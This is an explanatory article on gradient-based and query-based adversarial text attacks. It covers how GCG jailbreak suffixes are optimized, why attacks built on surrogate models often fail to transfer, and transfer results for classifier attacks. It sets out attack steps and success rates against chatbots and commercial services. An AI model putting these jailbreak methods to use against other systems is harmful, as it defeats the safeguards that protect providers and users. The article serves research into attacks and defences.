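# Why white-box text attacks often fail on models they were not built on

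## What a gradient-based text attack is and why it carries no guarantee

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, and developers build related networks that sort news stories, filter spam or follow a user's instructions while reading documents. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make one of these models fail. The model might assign a wrong label, answer a request it should refuse (a jailbreak), or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email (a prompt injection).

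A gradient-based text attack uses an optimization procedure to choose the wording, whereas many people write attacks by hand through trial and error. The procedure uses the model's gradients to find changes to the text that will push the output the way the attacker wants. This requires a full copy of the model, which someone attacking a commercial chatbot rarely has. They instead run the procedure on a model they can download, called the source model or surrogate, and then try the result on the chatbot, called the target model. Researchers say an attack transfers if it was optimized on the source and succeeds on the target.

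An attack built on a source model sometimes transfers to other models, but often it does not. No amount of work on the source model alone can guarantee transfer, and the proof takes a few lines once the mechanics are clear.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Model families often use different tokenizers, so two models can receive the same sentence as different token sequences. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned during training, and the network takes these numbers as the input to all its later computation.

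A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a chosen output. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Computing the loss takes one forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient takes an additional backward pass.

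Following the gradient is nearly all an image attack has to do, because pixel values are continuous and the attacker can shift each one slightly in the direction the gradient gives. In text, a small step from a word's embedding usually lands on a point that matches no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in their survey of the early work, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The attacker has to replace one real token with another, which moves the embedding a long way, so text attacks use the gradient as a guide to which replacement to try.

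### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A grey-box attack has access to neither, but uses the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. A black-box attack uses only the outputs themselves, or has no access to the model until the final attempt.

Authors define the labels differently, so the same experiment can be grey-box in one paper and black-box in another. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines white-box attacks as those with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, which is more than a gradient attack needs. "Gray-box" attacks have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks include both "score-based" attacks, which use the model's confidence scores,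 and "decision-based" attacks, which use only the final label.

A transfer attack is white-box towards the source model and black-box towards the target. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attackers train a substitute source model on the target's replies to their queries, while others use one or more existing models and never query the target. The first kind of attack uses some information about the target, but the second uses none, so the argument against any guarantee applies to it in full.

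### From one flipped character to GCG

The basic trick dates from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a classifier that reads text character by character. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single one at the character's place in the alphabet. Changing character a into character b then means subtracting one at a's place and adding one at b's place. The gradient has a slope for every place in that row, including the places that currently hold zero, so the estimated change in the loss is

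slope for b − slope for a.

One forward pass and one backward pass yield this estimate for every possible change. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character changes, and an attacker without the gradient would need a separate forward pass for each. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial attacks at every step. On a classifier of news topics, the search succeeded on more than 90 percent of the texts tried, even when success required the classifier to be 90 percent confident in its wrong answer.

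The same estimate works for tokens. Looking up a token's embedding in a table has no slope, but multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same result and does have one, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out in their account of these methods. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out the consequence. By the chain rule, the slope for putting token v at a given position equals the gradient with respect to the current embedding, multiplied entry by entry with v's embedding and summed (a dot product). For a swap from the current token a to a new token v, the predicted change in the loss is therefore

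gradient · (embedding of v − embedding of a).

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as linear from a to v, however far apart they are.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the formula to find short token sequences that cause errors on any input from a dataset. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, ranked the whole vocabulary by the predicted change, and then scored the top candidates by their actual loss on the batch. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, made these two stages, ranking and then scoring, explicit. They wanted to find prompts that draw out a language model's knowledge of facts and sentiment, rather than attack the model. At each step, their method picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the best predicted effect there, runs a forward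 pass for each, and keeps the best one.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned this into a jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that the procedure can change. It optimizes the suffix to maximize the probability that the model's reply begins with a phrase agreeing to the request and restating it. They reasoned that a model that has started to comply will probably go on. Maximizing the probability of one particular harmful answer would be too narrow, since many different answers would serve. The phrase restates the request because, if the attack aimed only at a first word of agreement, the optimizer could find a suffix that cancels the request and asks for something harmless.

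*Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack design, uses the name token-forcing loss for this objective. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss(x) = −log p(chosen opening | x),

where x is the full input. Take an opening of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.05 and the loss is about 3.0. If a swap in the suffix raises the second probability to 0.8, the product becomes 0.4 and the loss drops to about 0.9.

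GCG lowers this loss by repeating five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from these lists, each changing a single token.
4. Run a forward pass for each swap in the batch and record its true loss.
5. Commit the swap with the lowest true loss and start again.

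Unlike AutoPrompt, which settles on one position beforehand, GCG uses a batch that covers all positions in the suffix. Zou and colleagues report that, with the same number of forward passes per step, GCG forced the exact target string in 88 percent of cases and AutoPrompt in 25 percent. *Claudini* counts more than thirty descendants of GCG, most of which change the loss, the shortlist or the sampling but keep the overall scheme.

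GCG can also run on several requests and several source models at once by summing their losses and gradients. The one-hot gradient has an entry for each token in the vocabulary, so gradients from different models can be summed this way only if the models share a vocabulary, which is a sign of how closely the search depends on the details of the source models.

### Why each swap needs a forward pass

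A small example shows what can go wrong with the estimate. Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates, a and b, and the loss is

(a − 1)² + b².

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The two available replacement tokens are at (3, 0) and (1, 0).

For the swap to (3, 0), the gradient predicts a change in loss of −2 × 3 = −6, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1 and can't fall below zero. The true loss there is (3 − 1)² = 4, so the swap raises the loss by 3. For the swap to (1, 0), the predicted change is −2 and the real change is −1, which takes the loss to its minimum. Ranking by gradient therefore puts the harmful swap first. A forward pass on each swap gives the true losses, 4 and 0, so the search keeps the swap to (1, 0).

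For this loss, the true change equals the predicted change plus the squared length of the jump, which gives −6 + 9 = 3 for the first swap and −2 + 1 = −1 for the second. The predicted change grows in proportion to the length of the jump, but the error grows with its square, so the estimate is good for nearby tokens and can be worthless for distant ones. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models malfunction, starts from the observation that a Taylor approximation is most accurate close to where it was taken, yet AutoPrompt and GCG search the entire vocabulary and make up for bad estimates by testing many candidates.

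Xu and colleagues diagnose a related fault. The dot product increases with both a candidate's alignment with the downhill direction and its distance, so a distant, poorly aligned token can outrank a nearer, well-aligned one. They filter candidates by direction before considering distance. That helps with misaligned jumps, but it would not have fixed the example above, where both tokens lie exactly downhill, the better-ranked one overshoots, and only the true loss distinguishes them.

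The forward passes also let GCG tolerate a poor gradient, because it uses the gradient only to list candidates and then chooses among them by their true loss. This matters because the gradient's ranking is noisy in practice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The prediction need not be exact, since GCG still checks the true loss of each candidate it tries.

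However, every forward pass in step 4 runs on the source model, so the check uses the true loss only for that model. It removes the error in the gradient-based estimate of the source's loss but doesn't reduce the difference between the source's loss and the target's.

### No guarantee from the source alone

An attack that works only from the source model can use the model's weights, its gradients and unlimited computing time, but it returns a single string, x*, which includes the request and the suffix. An x* that works on the source also works on an exact copy of it, but fails on a target that refuses x* and behaves identically to the source on every other input.

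The attacker cannot tell which of the two targets they face, because they built x* using only the source, which is the same in both cases. A more powerful optimizer would return a different string, but there is also a target that refuses that string. Using several source models does not help either, because the second target can match any one of them on every prompt except x*. Testing the target beforehand on other prompts does not help, because both targets agree with the source on all of them. The attacker can tell the targets apart only by trying x* on the target or otherwise learning something about how the target handles it, and the attack then no longer relies on the source alone.

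The argument shows that a guarantee of transfer must come from an assumption about how the two models are related, and that no measurement on the source model can replace that assumption. It makes no claim about how often transfer fails. Ordinary training does not produce a model with one exception cut out of it, but a provider who puts a filter for one published attack string in front of a chatbot has built something very close to it.

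There are good reasons to expect that an attack built on one model will sometimes work on another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces this transfer to brittle features of the data, which are patterns that help a classifier predict correctly but that a small change to the input can flip. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn the same brittle patterns, so an attack that exploits one in the source model will often find it in the target. Transfer therefore depends on the two models using the pattern in a similar way.

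Two accurate models with access to the same inputs can be vulnerable to different changes, so an attack that fools one need not fool the other. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two classifiers of handwritten digits, both more than 98 percent accurate, where more than 60 percent of attacks transferred from one to the other. The researchers then added an artificial pattern to the digits and trained both models on the altered images. Small changes still fooled each model easily, but the changes were different for each, and fooling both at once required combining them.

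In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested how well an attacker could predict transfer under nearly ideal conditions. They trained one source model on handwritten digits, then 100 target models with the same architecture, training method and data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They made 100,000 adversarial images, 100 from each of 1,000 originals, and tried each one on all 100 targets. The share of targets that an image fooled depended mostly on which original it came from. The standard deviation of that share was 0.18 across all the images but averaged only 0.02 among images made from the same original.

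Some inputs do transfer more readily than others, and an attacker who could train copies of the target might learn to estimate each input's probability of transferring. Katzir and Elovici conclude that without the target's parameters, it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool it. Their models were small image classifiers, and they are concerned with attackers for whom a single failure is a disaster, such as someone trying to walk past an airport camera. An attacker who can retry freely needs only a decent success rate.

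### What an assumption would buy

Suppose that the source and target losses differ by at most e on every input. Write S(x) for the source's loss and T(x) for the target's, let s be the string with the lowest source loss, and let t be the string with the lowest target loss. Then

T(s) ≤ S(s) + e ≤ S(t) + e ≤ T(t) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the assumption. The middle step holds because s is the source's best string, so S(s) cannot exceed S(t). A string chosen using only the source therefore comes within 2e of the best anyone could do on the target with full access to it.

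The bound cannot be improved. Suppose two strings both have a source loss of 1, but the first has a target loss of 1 + e and the second 1 − e. The assumption holds, and an attacker who sees only the source losses has no reason to prefer either string. If the attacker picks the first, its target loss is exactly 2e above the optimum. Real searches can do worse, because GCG does not find the source's true minimum. If it stops h above that minimum, the bound becomes 2e + h.

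The token-forcing loss is a logarithm, so a gap of 2e in the loss corresponds to a factor of exp(2e) in probability. Suppose the best possible string would make the target produce the chosen opening 90 percent of the time. With e = 0.1, the source's string is guaranteed to do so at least about 74 percent of the time. With e = 2, the factor is about 55 and the guaranteed minimum falls below 2 percent. The bound is also not useful for a target that resists every string, because even a string close to the best one would rarely produce the opening.

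The assumption is demanding because it must hold on every input. Two models can have almost the same loss on every prompt in a large test set and still differ enormously on one string, as with the target that has a single exception. A test set can measure only average closeness, which is not enough for the bound.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove a more refined result for images. They treat the source and target models as draws from two distributions and split an attack's expected failure on the target into two parts: its failure on the source models, and a gap that depends on how far the two distributions differ in the respects that matter to attacks. In standard statistical theory, good performance on a sample carries over to new cases on the assumption that both come from the same distribution.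 They note that this assumption fails here. Image networks with different architectures do not come from the same distribution, even when they are trained on identical data. An attacker can reduce the first part as far as they like by optimizing, but can't know the size of the second without knowing something about the target.

### Why optimization looks for the exceptions

If an attacker picked a string at random from ordinary English, two well-trained models would probably treat it much alike. The trouble is that the attacker does not pick at random. Write the source's loss as the target's loss plus a discrepancy:

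S(x) = T(x) + d(x).

A search for low values of S will find strings where T is low, but also strings where d is strongly negative, meaning that the source is much easier to fool than the target. An attacker using only the source can't tell the two apart. The gradient of S splits in the same way, so every step downhill follows a mixture of the slope the models share and the slope specific to the source.

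Suppose 1,000 candidate strings all have a loss of exactly 5 on the target, and each string's source loss differs from its target loss by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest source loss among the 1,000 will average about 1.8, and testing more candidates would lower it further. The attacker sees the probability of the chosen opening rise from under 1 percent to about 17 percent on the source model, while on the target it stays under 1 percent.

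Now suppose the target's losses also vary around the same average of 5, by the same amount as the discrepancy and independently of it. The best string on the source will then have a source loss near 0.4 and a target loss near 2.7, so about half of the apparent gain carries over to the target. This case is more realistic than the first, and it fits the general pattern in which attacks transfer, but less well than hoped. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, in which the top scorer in a large field has usually been lucky as well as good. Research on image attacks calls it overfitting to the surrogate, and Zheng and colleagues cite it as the standard explanation for weak transfer.

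Text gives a further reason to expect a large discrepancy. GCG does not require its suffixes to make sense, and Cardoso and colleagues observe that they are usually gibberish, mixing languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Models have seen little or nothing like this in training. Katzir and Elovici argue that where training data is thin, a network's behaviour depends largely on its random starting weights, because training hardly changes its behaviour there. Two models that agree closely on normal prose have therefore not been trained to agree on such strings, and the search moves toward inputs where the source model is least informative about any other model. This part of the argument extrapolates from image classifiers, and brittle features shared between models would make the discrepancy smaller than random chance suggests. Experiments have to establish how strong each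 effect is, and the first results for GCG ranged from high success on some commercial chatbots to about 2 percent on Claude.

### How to count a transfer

Researchers report transfer in several ways, and the results can differ enough to mislead. Suppose a researcher takes 100 requests that a model should refuse and optimizes one attack string for each on the source model. On the source, 80 of the strings succeed. Of those 80, 12 also succeed on the target model, and none of the other 20 do. When the researcher sends the target all 100 requests without the strings, it answers 4 of the 12 requests whose strings had succeeded on it and refuses the other 96 requests.

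| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) on the source | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Transfer, out of all attempts | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Transfer, out of source successes | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| ASR on the target with no attack | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Change in ASR on the target | 12% − 4% | 8 points |

The 12 percent is the success rate an attacker can expect from the whole procedure. The 15 percent measures only the step from one model to the other, so it is the fairer figure for comparing source models that are not equally easy to break. But the conditional rate can make a weak method look good. A method that succeeds on the source only twice and transfers once has a conditional rate of 50 percent and is nearly useless. Katzir and Elovici count an example as transferred only if it fools both models, which excludes strings that fail on the source but work on the target.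 If 5 of the other 20 strings had worked on the target, its ASR would have been 17 percent, while the conditional rate would have stayed at 15 percent.

The change in ASR measures what the attack contributed. A third of the apparent successes here were requests that the target would have answered anyway. When the target is permissive, subtracting such requests can remove most of the reported ASR. The change can even be negative if gibberish at the end of a request makes a model refuse what it would otherwise have answered.

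All of these figures depend on what counts as a success. The token-forcing loss rewards an agreeable opening, but a model can open agreeably and then refuse or wander off the subject. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, used GCG to attack seven open models directly and scored the same replies in two ways. A check for refusal phrases near the start of the reply gave an average ASR of 74.1 percent. GPT-4, judging whether the reply did what the request asked, gave 64.3 percent. The gap varied by model. Both methods gave 47 percent on one of the Llama 2 models, while on Gemma-7B the phrase check gave 90 percent and the judge gave 63.

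## Word changes that fool text classifiers, 2018 to 2026

Researchers measured how well text attacks transfer between classifiers several years before they measured it for chatbots. A sentiment classifier labels a review positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels a news story with a subject such as sport or business. An attack succeeds if it changes the label while the text still means the same thing to a reader. Every test text comes with a correct label, so scoring these attacks is much simpler than scoring a jailbreak.

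Most of the experiments use the same few public datasets. AG News contains short news stories on four topics, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, IMDB contains long film reviews, and MR and SST contain single sentences from film reviews. The older target models are LSTMs, which read a text word by word while updating a memory, and CNNs, which look for short patterns of words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a larger network that learns from a great deal of unlabelled text before being trained to classify. ALBERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and XLNet are related models.

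### What counts as a small change

An attacker can cap how much each pixel of an image changes, but text has no obvious equivalent, as Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. They used edit distance, the number of character edits that separate two texts, and wrote an attack that misspells the words that matter most to the classifier. A word-based model looks up each word in a fixed dictionary. A misspelled word usually isn't there, so the model receives a generic "unknown" entry, while a human reader hardly notices the typo. The misspellings cut accuracy by 68 percent on average for an LSTM that reads words and by 48 percent for a CNN that reads characters.

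Other attacks replace whole words and have to keep the sentence's meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became the standard example. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by importance, measured by how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it lists up to 50 synonyms and discards those with a different part of speech, as well as those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate sentence-comparison model. If any remaining synonym flips the label, the attack uses the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

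These rules shrink the search. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence allows about 600,000 single-word replacements. Limiting each word to 50 synonyms reduces that to at most 1,000, and the filters remove many of those. The rules also make the attack succeed less often. Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on attacked MR sentences was 11.5 percent with the sentence-meaning check and 6.2 percent without it. Even with the check, some replacements are poor, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man showing someone money. Human judges gave the original and altered MR sentences the same label 92 percent of the time, so a few of the attack's successes may have changed the sentiment.

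### Early tests of transfer

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's Perspective API, an online service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They had no access to its weights, so they trained a source model on Wikipedia comments and ran the character-swapping attack HotFlip on it. They then trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices and used it to alter 136 toxic comments until the source model rated them below 0.5. Perspective's average rating fell only from 0.90 to 0.67. Its label changed from "toxic" to either "uncertain" or "non-toxic" for 42 percent of the comments.

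Whole-word changes could transfer much less well than that. Jin and colleagues collected altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on two others. BERT correctly labelled 87.9 percent of the reviews that had fooled an LSTM and 90.2 percent of those that had fooled a CNN. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 90.9 percent, so it may have made most of these errors anyway. Transfer from the LSTM to the CNN was the most successful, with the CNN labelling 74.9 percent of the reviews correctly. Transfer was stronger on a task where the model decides whether one short sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from more than 84 percent on unaltered pairs to between 49 and 68 percent on altered ones.

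An attacker can also add text to the original instead of changing it. The universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues were gibberish. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that read more like English. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted those numbers using the classifier's gradient, computed back through the generator. They kept the numbers close to their starting values because the generator otherwise produces bad text. From 256 starting points, they chose phrases that combined a large effect on the classifier with a low loss under the language model GPT-2, a rough measure of fluency. They also banned words that express sentiment, since these would change the correct answer.

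Song and colleagues optimized triggers on an LSTM, where one eight-word phrase reduced accuracy on positive SST sentences from 89 to 27 percent and another reduced accuracy on negative sentences from 83 to 9 percent. When they tried triggers from the LSTM on BERT, accuracy dropped by 14 percent on positive sentences and 51 percent on negative ones. Triggers from BERT reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 41 percent on positive sentences and 25 percent on negative ones. How well triggers transfer between the same two models therefore depends on which model is the source and which label the attacker wants to overturn.

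### Tokenization, architecture and shared data

An LSTM and BERT differ in size, design, training data and tokenizer, so comparing them cannot show which difference affects transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, assembled 63 classifiers and varied one feature at a time. They attacked each source model with two synonym-replacement methods, one greedy and one that evolves a population of candidate texts. Neither method uses gradients, so the results concern the transfer of word changes in general.

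For a baseline, they trained each model twice with different random starting weights and measured transfer between the two copies. They then measured how far transfer fell below this baseline when the source differed from the target in one feature. These are the shortfalls on AG News, in percentage points:

| What differs | Greedy attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, characters or both) | 28.6 | 3.0 |
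| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Pre-trained word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The order was the same on MR. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. With the evolutionary method, even changing the tokenization led to a drop of only a few points.

Yuan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the words each model relies on. In one headline, most of the models relied mainly on the same three words. The BERT family relied on more of the sentence, and character-based models showed a different pattern from both. Replacing a keyword that decides the label for an LSTM may therefore have little effect on BERT. On AG News, successful examples from LSTMs and CNNs fooled the BERT family 17 to 19 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for examples from within the family. Transfer was again lopsided, as examples from the BERT family fooled LSTMs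 36 percent of the time.

Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose a small group of models, then attacked the average of their outputs. The resulting examples transferred better than those built on a typical single model, and in some cases better than examples built on one copy of a model and tested on another copy. The gains diminished beyond six models.

They then derived a list of replacement rules from a group of six models. Each rule gives a correct label, a word and a synonym to replace it. An attacker can apply the rules without querying the target. With up to 30 percent of the words changed, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0 percent of the time on AG News. The greedy attack, run directly on each target with an average of 176 queries, succeeded 69.1 percent of the time. On the BERT family, both attacks succeeded about 33 percent of the time.

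The rules worked largely because the models had learned from the same data. Two synonyms can appear with very different labels in a training set by chance, and a classifier learns these chance associations along with the words' meanings. When Yuan and colleagues built rules just by counting which words appeared with which labels, without using any model, the rules still succeeded 39.6 percent of the time. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because models learn the same brittle patterns from shared data. The 69 percent is therefore an optimistic figure for attackers, who often won't have the target's training set. It is also optimistic because some of the 63 targets were used to produce the rules.

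### Many samples instead of one string

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) built the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which produces a distribution of altered texts. It uses a table of numbers with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. At the start, nearly all the probability in each row is on the original token.

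The table gets around the problem that a small step from one word's embedding usually lands on no word at all. Suppose a position has a 70 percent chance of "film" and a 30 percent chance of "movie". GBDA gives the model the blend

0.7 × (embedding of "film") + 0.3 × (embedding of "movie").

The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the table. GBDA also adds random noise to the probabilities during the search (a technique called Gumbel-softmax), which makes each blend more like a draw of one token. The loss has three parts. The first falls as the wrong label overtakes the right one, the second penalizes text that is improbable under a language model, and the third penalizes changes in meaning. When the search ends, the attacker draws one token for each position from the table.

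For the transfer tests, Guo and colleagues optimized a table for each of 1,000 test texts on GPT-2, trained as a classifier. They drew up to 1,000 samples from each table and tried them on the target model until one changed its predicted label. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1 to 8.8 percent on AG News, with an average of 107 queries, and from 93.0 to 8.5 percent on IMDB, with an average of 116. The same tables reduced IMDB accuracy to 13.1 percent on ALBERT, 17.4 percent on RoBERTa and 12.1 percent on XLNet. GPT-2 and BERT use different tokenizers, but the attack passes ordinary text between them, and Guo and colleagues scored the attack after converting its tokens to text and back.

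These results look far better than the earlier ones, but they answer a different question. Suppose that 2 percent of the texts in one review's distribution would fool the target. A single sample has a 2 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one of 100 samples works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent,

and with 1,000 samples success is almost certain. If no text in the distribution fools the target, more samples don't help. An accuracy of 8.8 percent after up to 1,000 tries is therefore compatible with a very low success rate for any one string.

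The gradient search on GPT-2 raises the share of good samples far above what random edits would achieve, but the attacker still needs the target's answers to find one that works. The method therefore suits someone who can repeatedly test versions of a review against a public service much better than someone whose account would be blocked after the first rejected message.

Guo and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better with a weaker penalty for changing the meaning. The samples differed more from the original text and fooled other models in fewer queries.

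### Attacks that query the target

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a source model. TextFooler, for example, uses the probabilities the target assigns to its labels. That makes it a grey-box attack, although Jin and colleagues call it black-box because it needs no gradients. It queries the target for each word it deletes, to rank the words by importance, and for each candidate synonym, so the number of queries grows with the length of the text. Against BERT it used an average of 166 queries on MR sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 on IMDB reviews of about 215. It reduced BERT's IMDB accuracy to 13.6 percent by changing 6.1 percent of the words. The attack was much weaker when Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of ranking them, leaving BERT's accuracy on MR at 68.3 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the full method.

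Many services return only a label, and deleting one word usually doesn't change it, so an attacker cannot rank words by deleting them. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, the attack keeps those words, alters others at random and queries the target. If the label nearly always stays the same, the group is probably a pivot set. The attack starts with single words and adds one at a time until the estimated rate at which the label stays the same passes a threshold. It then replaces the pivot words with near-synonyms.

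Every test uses a query, and PivotAttack is limited to 100. It therefore treats the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing which slot machine to try next, and uses more queries on groups whose ranking is still uncertain. Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 47.5 percent of MR sentences but only 9.7 percent of the much longer Yelp reviews. Liang and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, on a dataset of questions in ten topics. The attack succeeded 93.5 percent of the time when the model was only prompted and 46.2 percent of the time after it was trained for the task.

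Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) combine existing label-only attacks in *OASIS*. They observe that different attacks succeed on different texts, so running several in sequence should succeed on more. Each sequence contains three of seven attacks, which gives 210 possible orders. They chose one by testing candidates on 100 MR sentences against their own copy of BERT, then used it unchanged on other models and datasets, with up to 1,000 queries per text. Only the order of the attacks transfers from BERT to the target, because the attacks write each altered text anew using the target's labels.

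On a trained Qwen2.5, OASIS succeeded on 42.0 percent of SST sentences and 64.2 percent of Yelp reviews, compared with 37.5 and 61.3 percent for the best single attack. On the ten-topic questions, a rival sequence that began with the strongest single attack succeeded 49.5 percent of the time, although that attack alone succeeded 55.8 percent of the time. This is hard to explain, because a sequence should succeed wherever its first attack does. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

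### SEP-Attack and the return to surrogates

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, go back to transfer, with a budget of ten attempts on the target. To attack BERT, for example, they use ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates. The method reads the surrogates' label probabilities and doesn't use gradients. It works as follows:

1. Draw four different sets of weights for the surrogates, so that each set trusts some models more than others.
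2. For each set, replace important words with synonyms until about 20 percent of the text has changed.
3. Restore the original words that contribute least, until the change is within 15 percent.
4. Repeat the replacing and restoring for ten rounds, saving a candidate each time.
5. Rank all the candidates and try the best ten on the target.

The ranking favours candidates that still fool the surrogates after a few words are swapped for close synonyms. A text that works only in one exact wording is more likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogates.

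SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 58.8 percent of AG News stories, 70.2 percent of MR sentences, 93.0 percent of Yelp reviews and 99.1 percent of IMDB reviews. With the same budget, an earlier method that ran TextFooler on a group of surrogate models had success rates of 13 to 37 percent, and the replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues had rates of 22 to 43 percent. SEP-Attack also fooled Google Cloud's sentiment service on 75.3 percent of Yelp reviews and Alibaba's on 64.1 percent. On Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, three chat models well behind the best of 2026, it succeeded on 32 to 42 percent of AG News stories and 64 to 73 percent of Yelp reviews.

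Liu and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier methods did poorly. The TextFooler version gave every surrogate equal weight, although some predict the target's behavior better than others. It measured a word's importance by deleting the word, which disturbs the rest of the sentence and makes the scores misleading. It also made only one pass through the text, so it could not correct an early mistake. The replacement rules ignore differences in meaning between the texts they are applied to.

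Their experiments support some parts of this account better than others. On AG News, the full method succeeded 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent with random weights and 58.4 percent without the final ranking, so neither refinement made much difference. Letting the search overshoot and then restore words mattered more, since success fell to 50.2 percent when the ceiling in step 2 was 17.5 percent instead of 20. None of these tests used equal weights, so the complaint about equal trust remains plausible but unproven.

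The length of the text probably matters too. A limit of 15 percent of the words allows about six changes in a typical AG News story and more than 30 in an IMDB review. TextFooler, guided by BERT's probabilities, changed only 6 percent of the words in an IMDB review on average. An attacker working from surrogates has poorer information but can make up for it by changing more words, if the text is long enough to hide the changes.

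Yelp is the one dataset on which all five main attacks have published results:

| Attack | What it observes from the target | Queries per text | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, Jin and colleagues | Label probabilities | 827 on average | BERT | 93% |
| GBDA, Guo and colleagues | Labels | 43 on average, at most 1,000 | BERT | 97% |
| PivotAttack, Liang and colleagues | Labels | At most 100 | BERT | 10% |
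| OASIS, Chen and colleagues | Labels | At most 1,000 | DistilBERT | 75% |
| SEP-Attack, Liu and colleagues | Labels, to see whether an attempt worked | At most 10 | BERT | 93% |

The success rates for TextFooler and GBDA here are the share of the classifier's originally correct labels that the attack changed. PivotAttack scored far below the others, but it changed only 1 percent of the words on average, while TextFooler changed 14 percent.

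The test conditions matter as much as the methods. LeapAttack, an older label-only attack, succeeded against BERT on Yelp 6.1 percent of the time in tests by Liang and colleagues and 31.7 percent of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues. Both studies used a budget of 100 queries.

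## Suffixes said to be universal, retested on thirteen open models

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes can be universal as well as transferable. A universal suffix works on many requests, including ones the attacker did not use while optimizing it. Many researchers concluded that such suffixes transfer well in general. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested that belief on thirteen open models and found that transfer depends heavily on the target.

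### The 2023 results

The source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, small open chatbots that each came in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (written 7B and 13B). Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on the Vicuna pair and a third on all four models, using 25 harmful requests each time. They then appended the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to five commercial chatbots. These are the success rates in percent:

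| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
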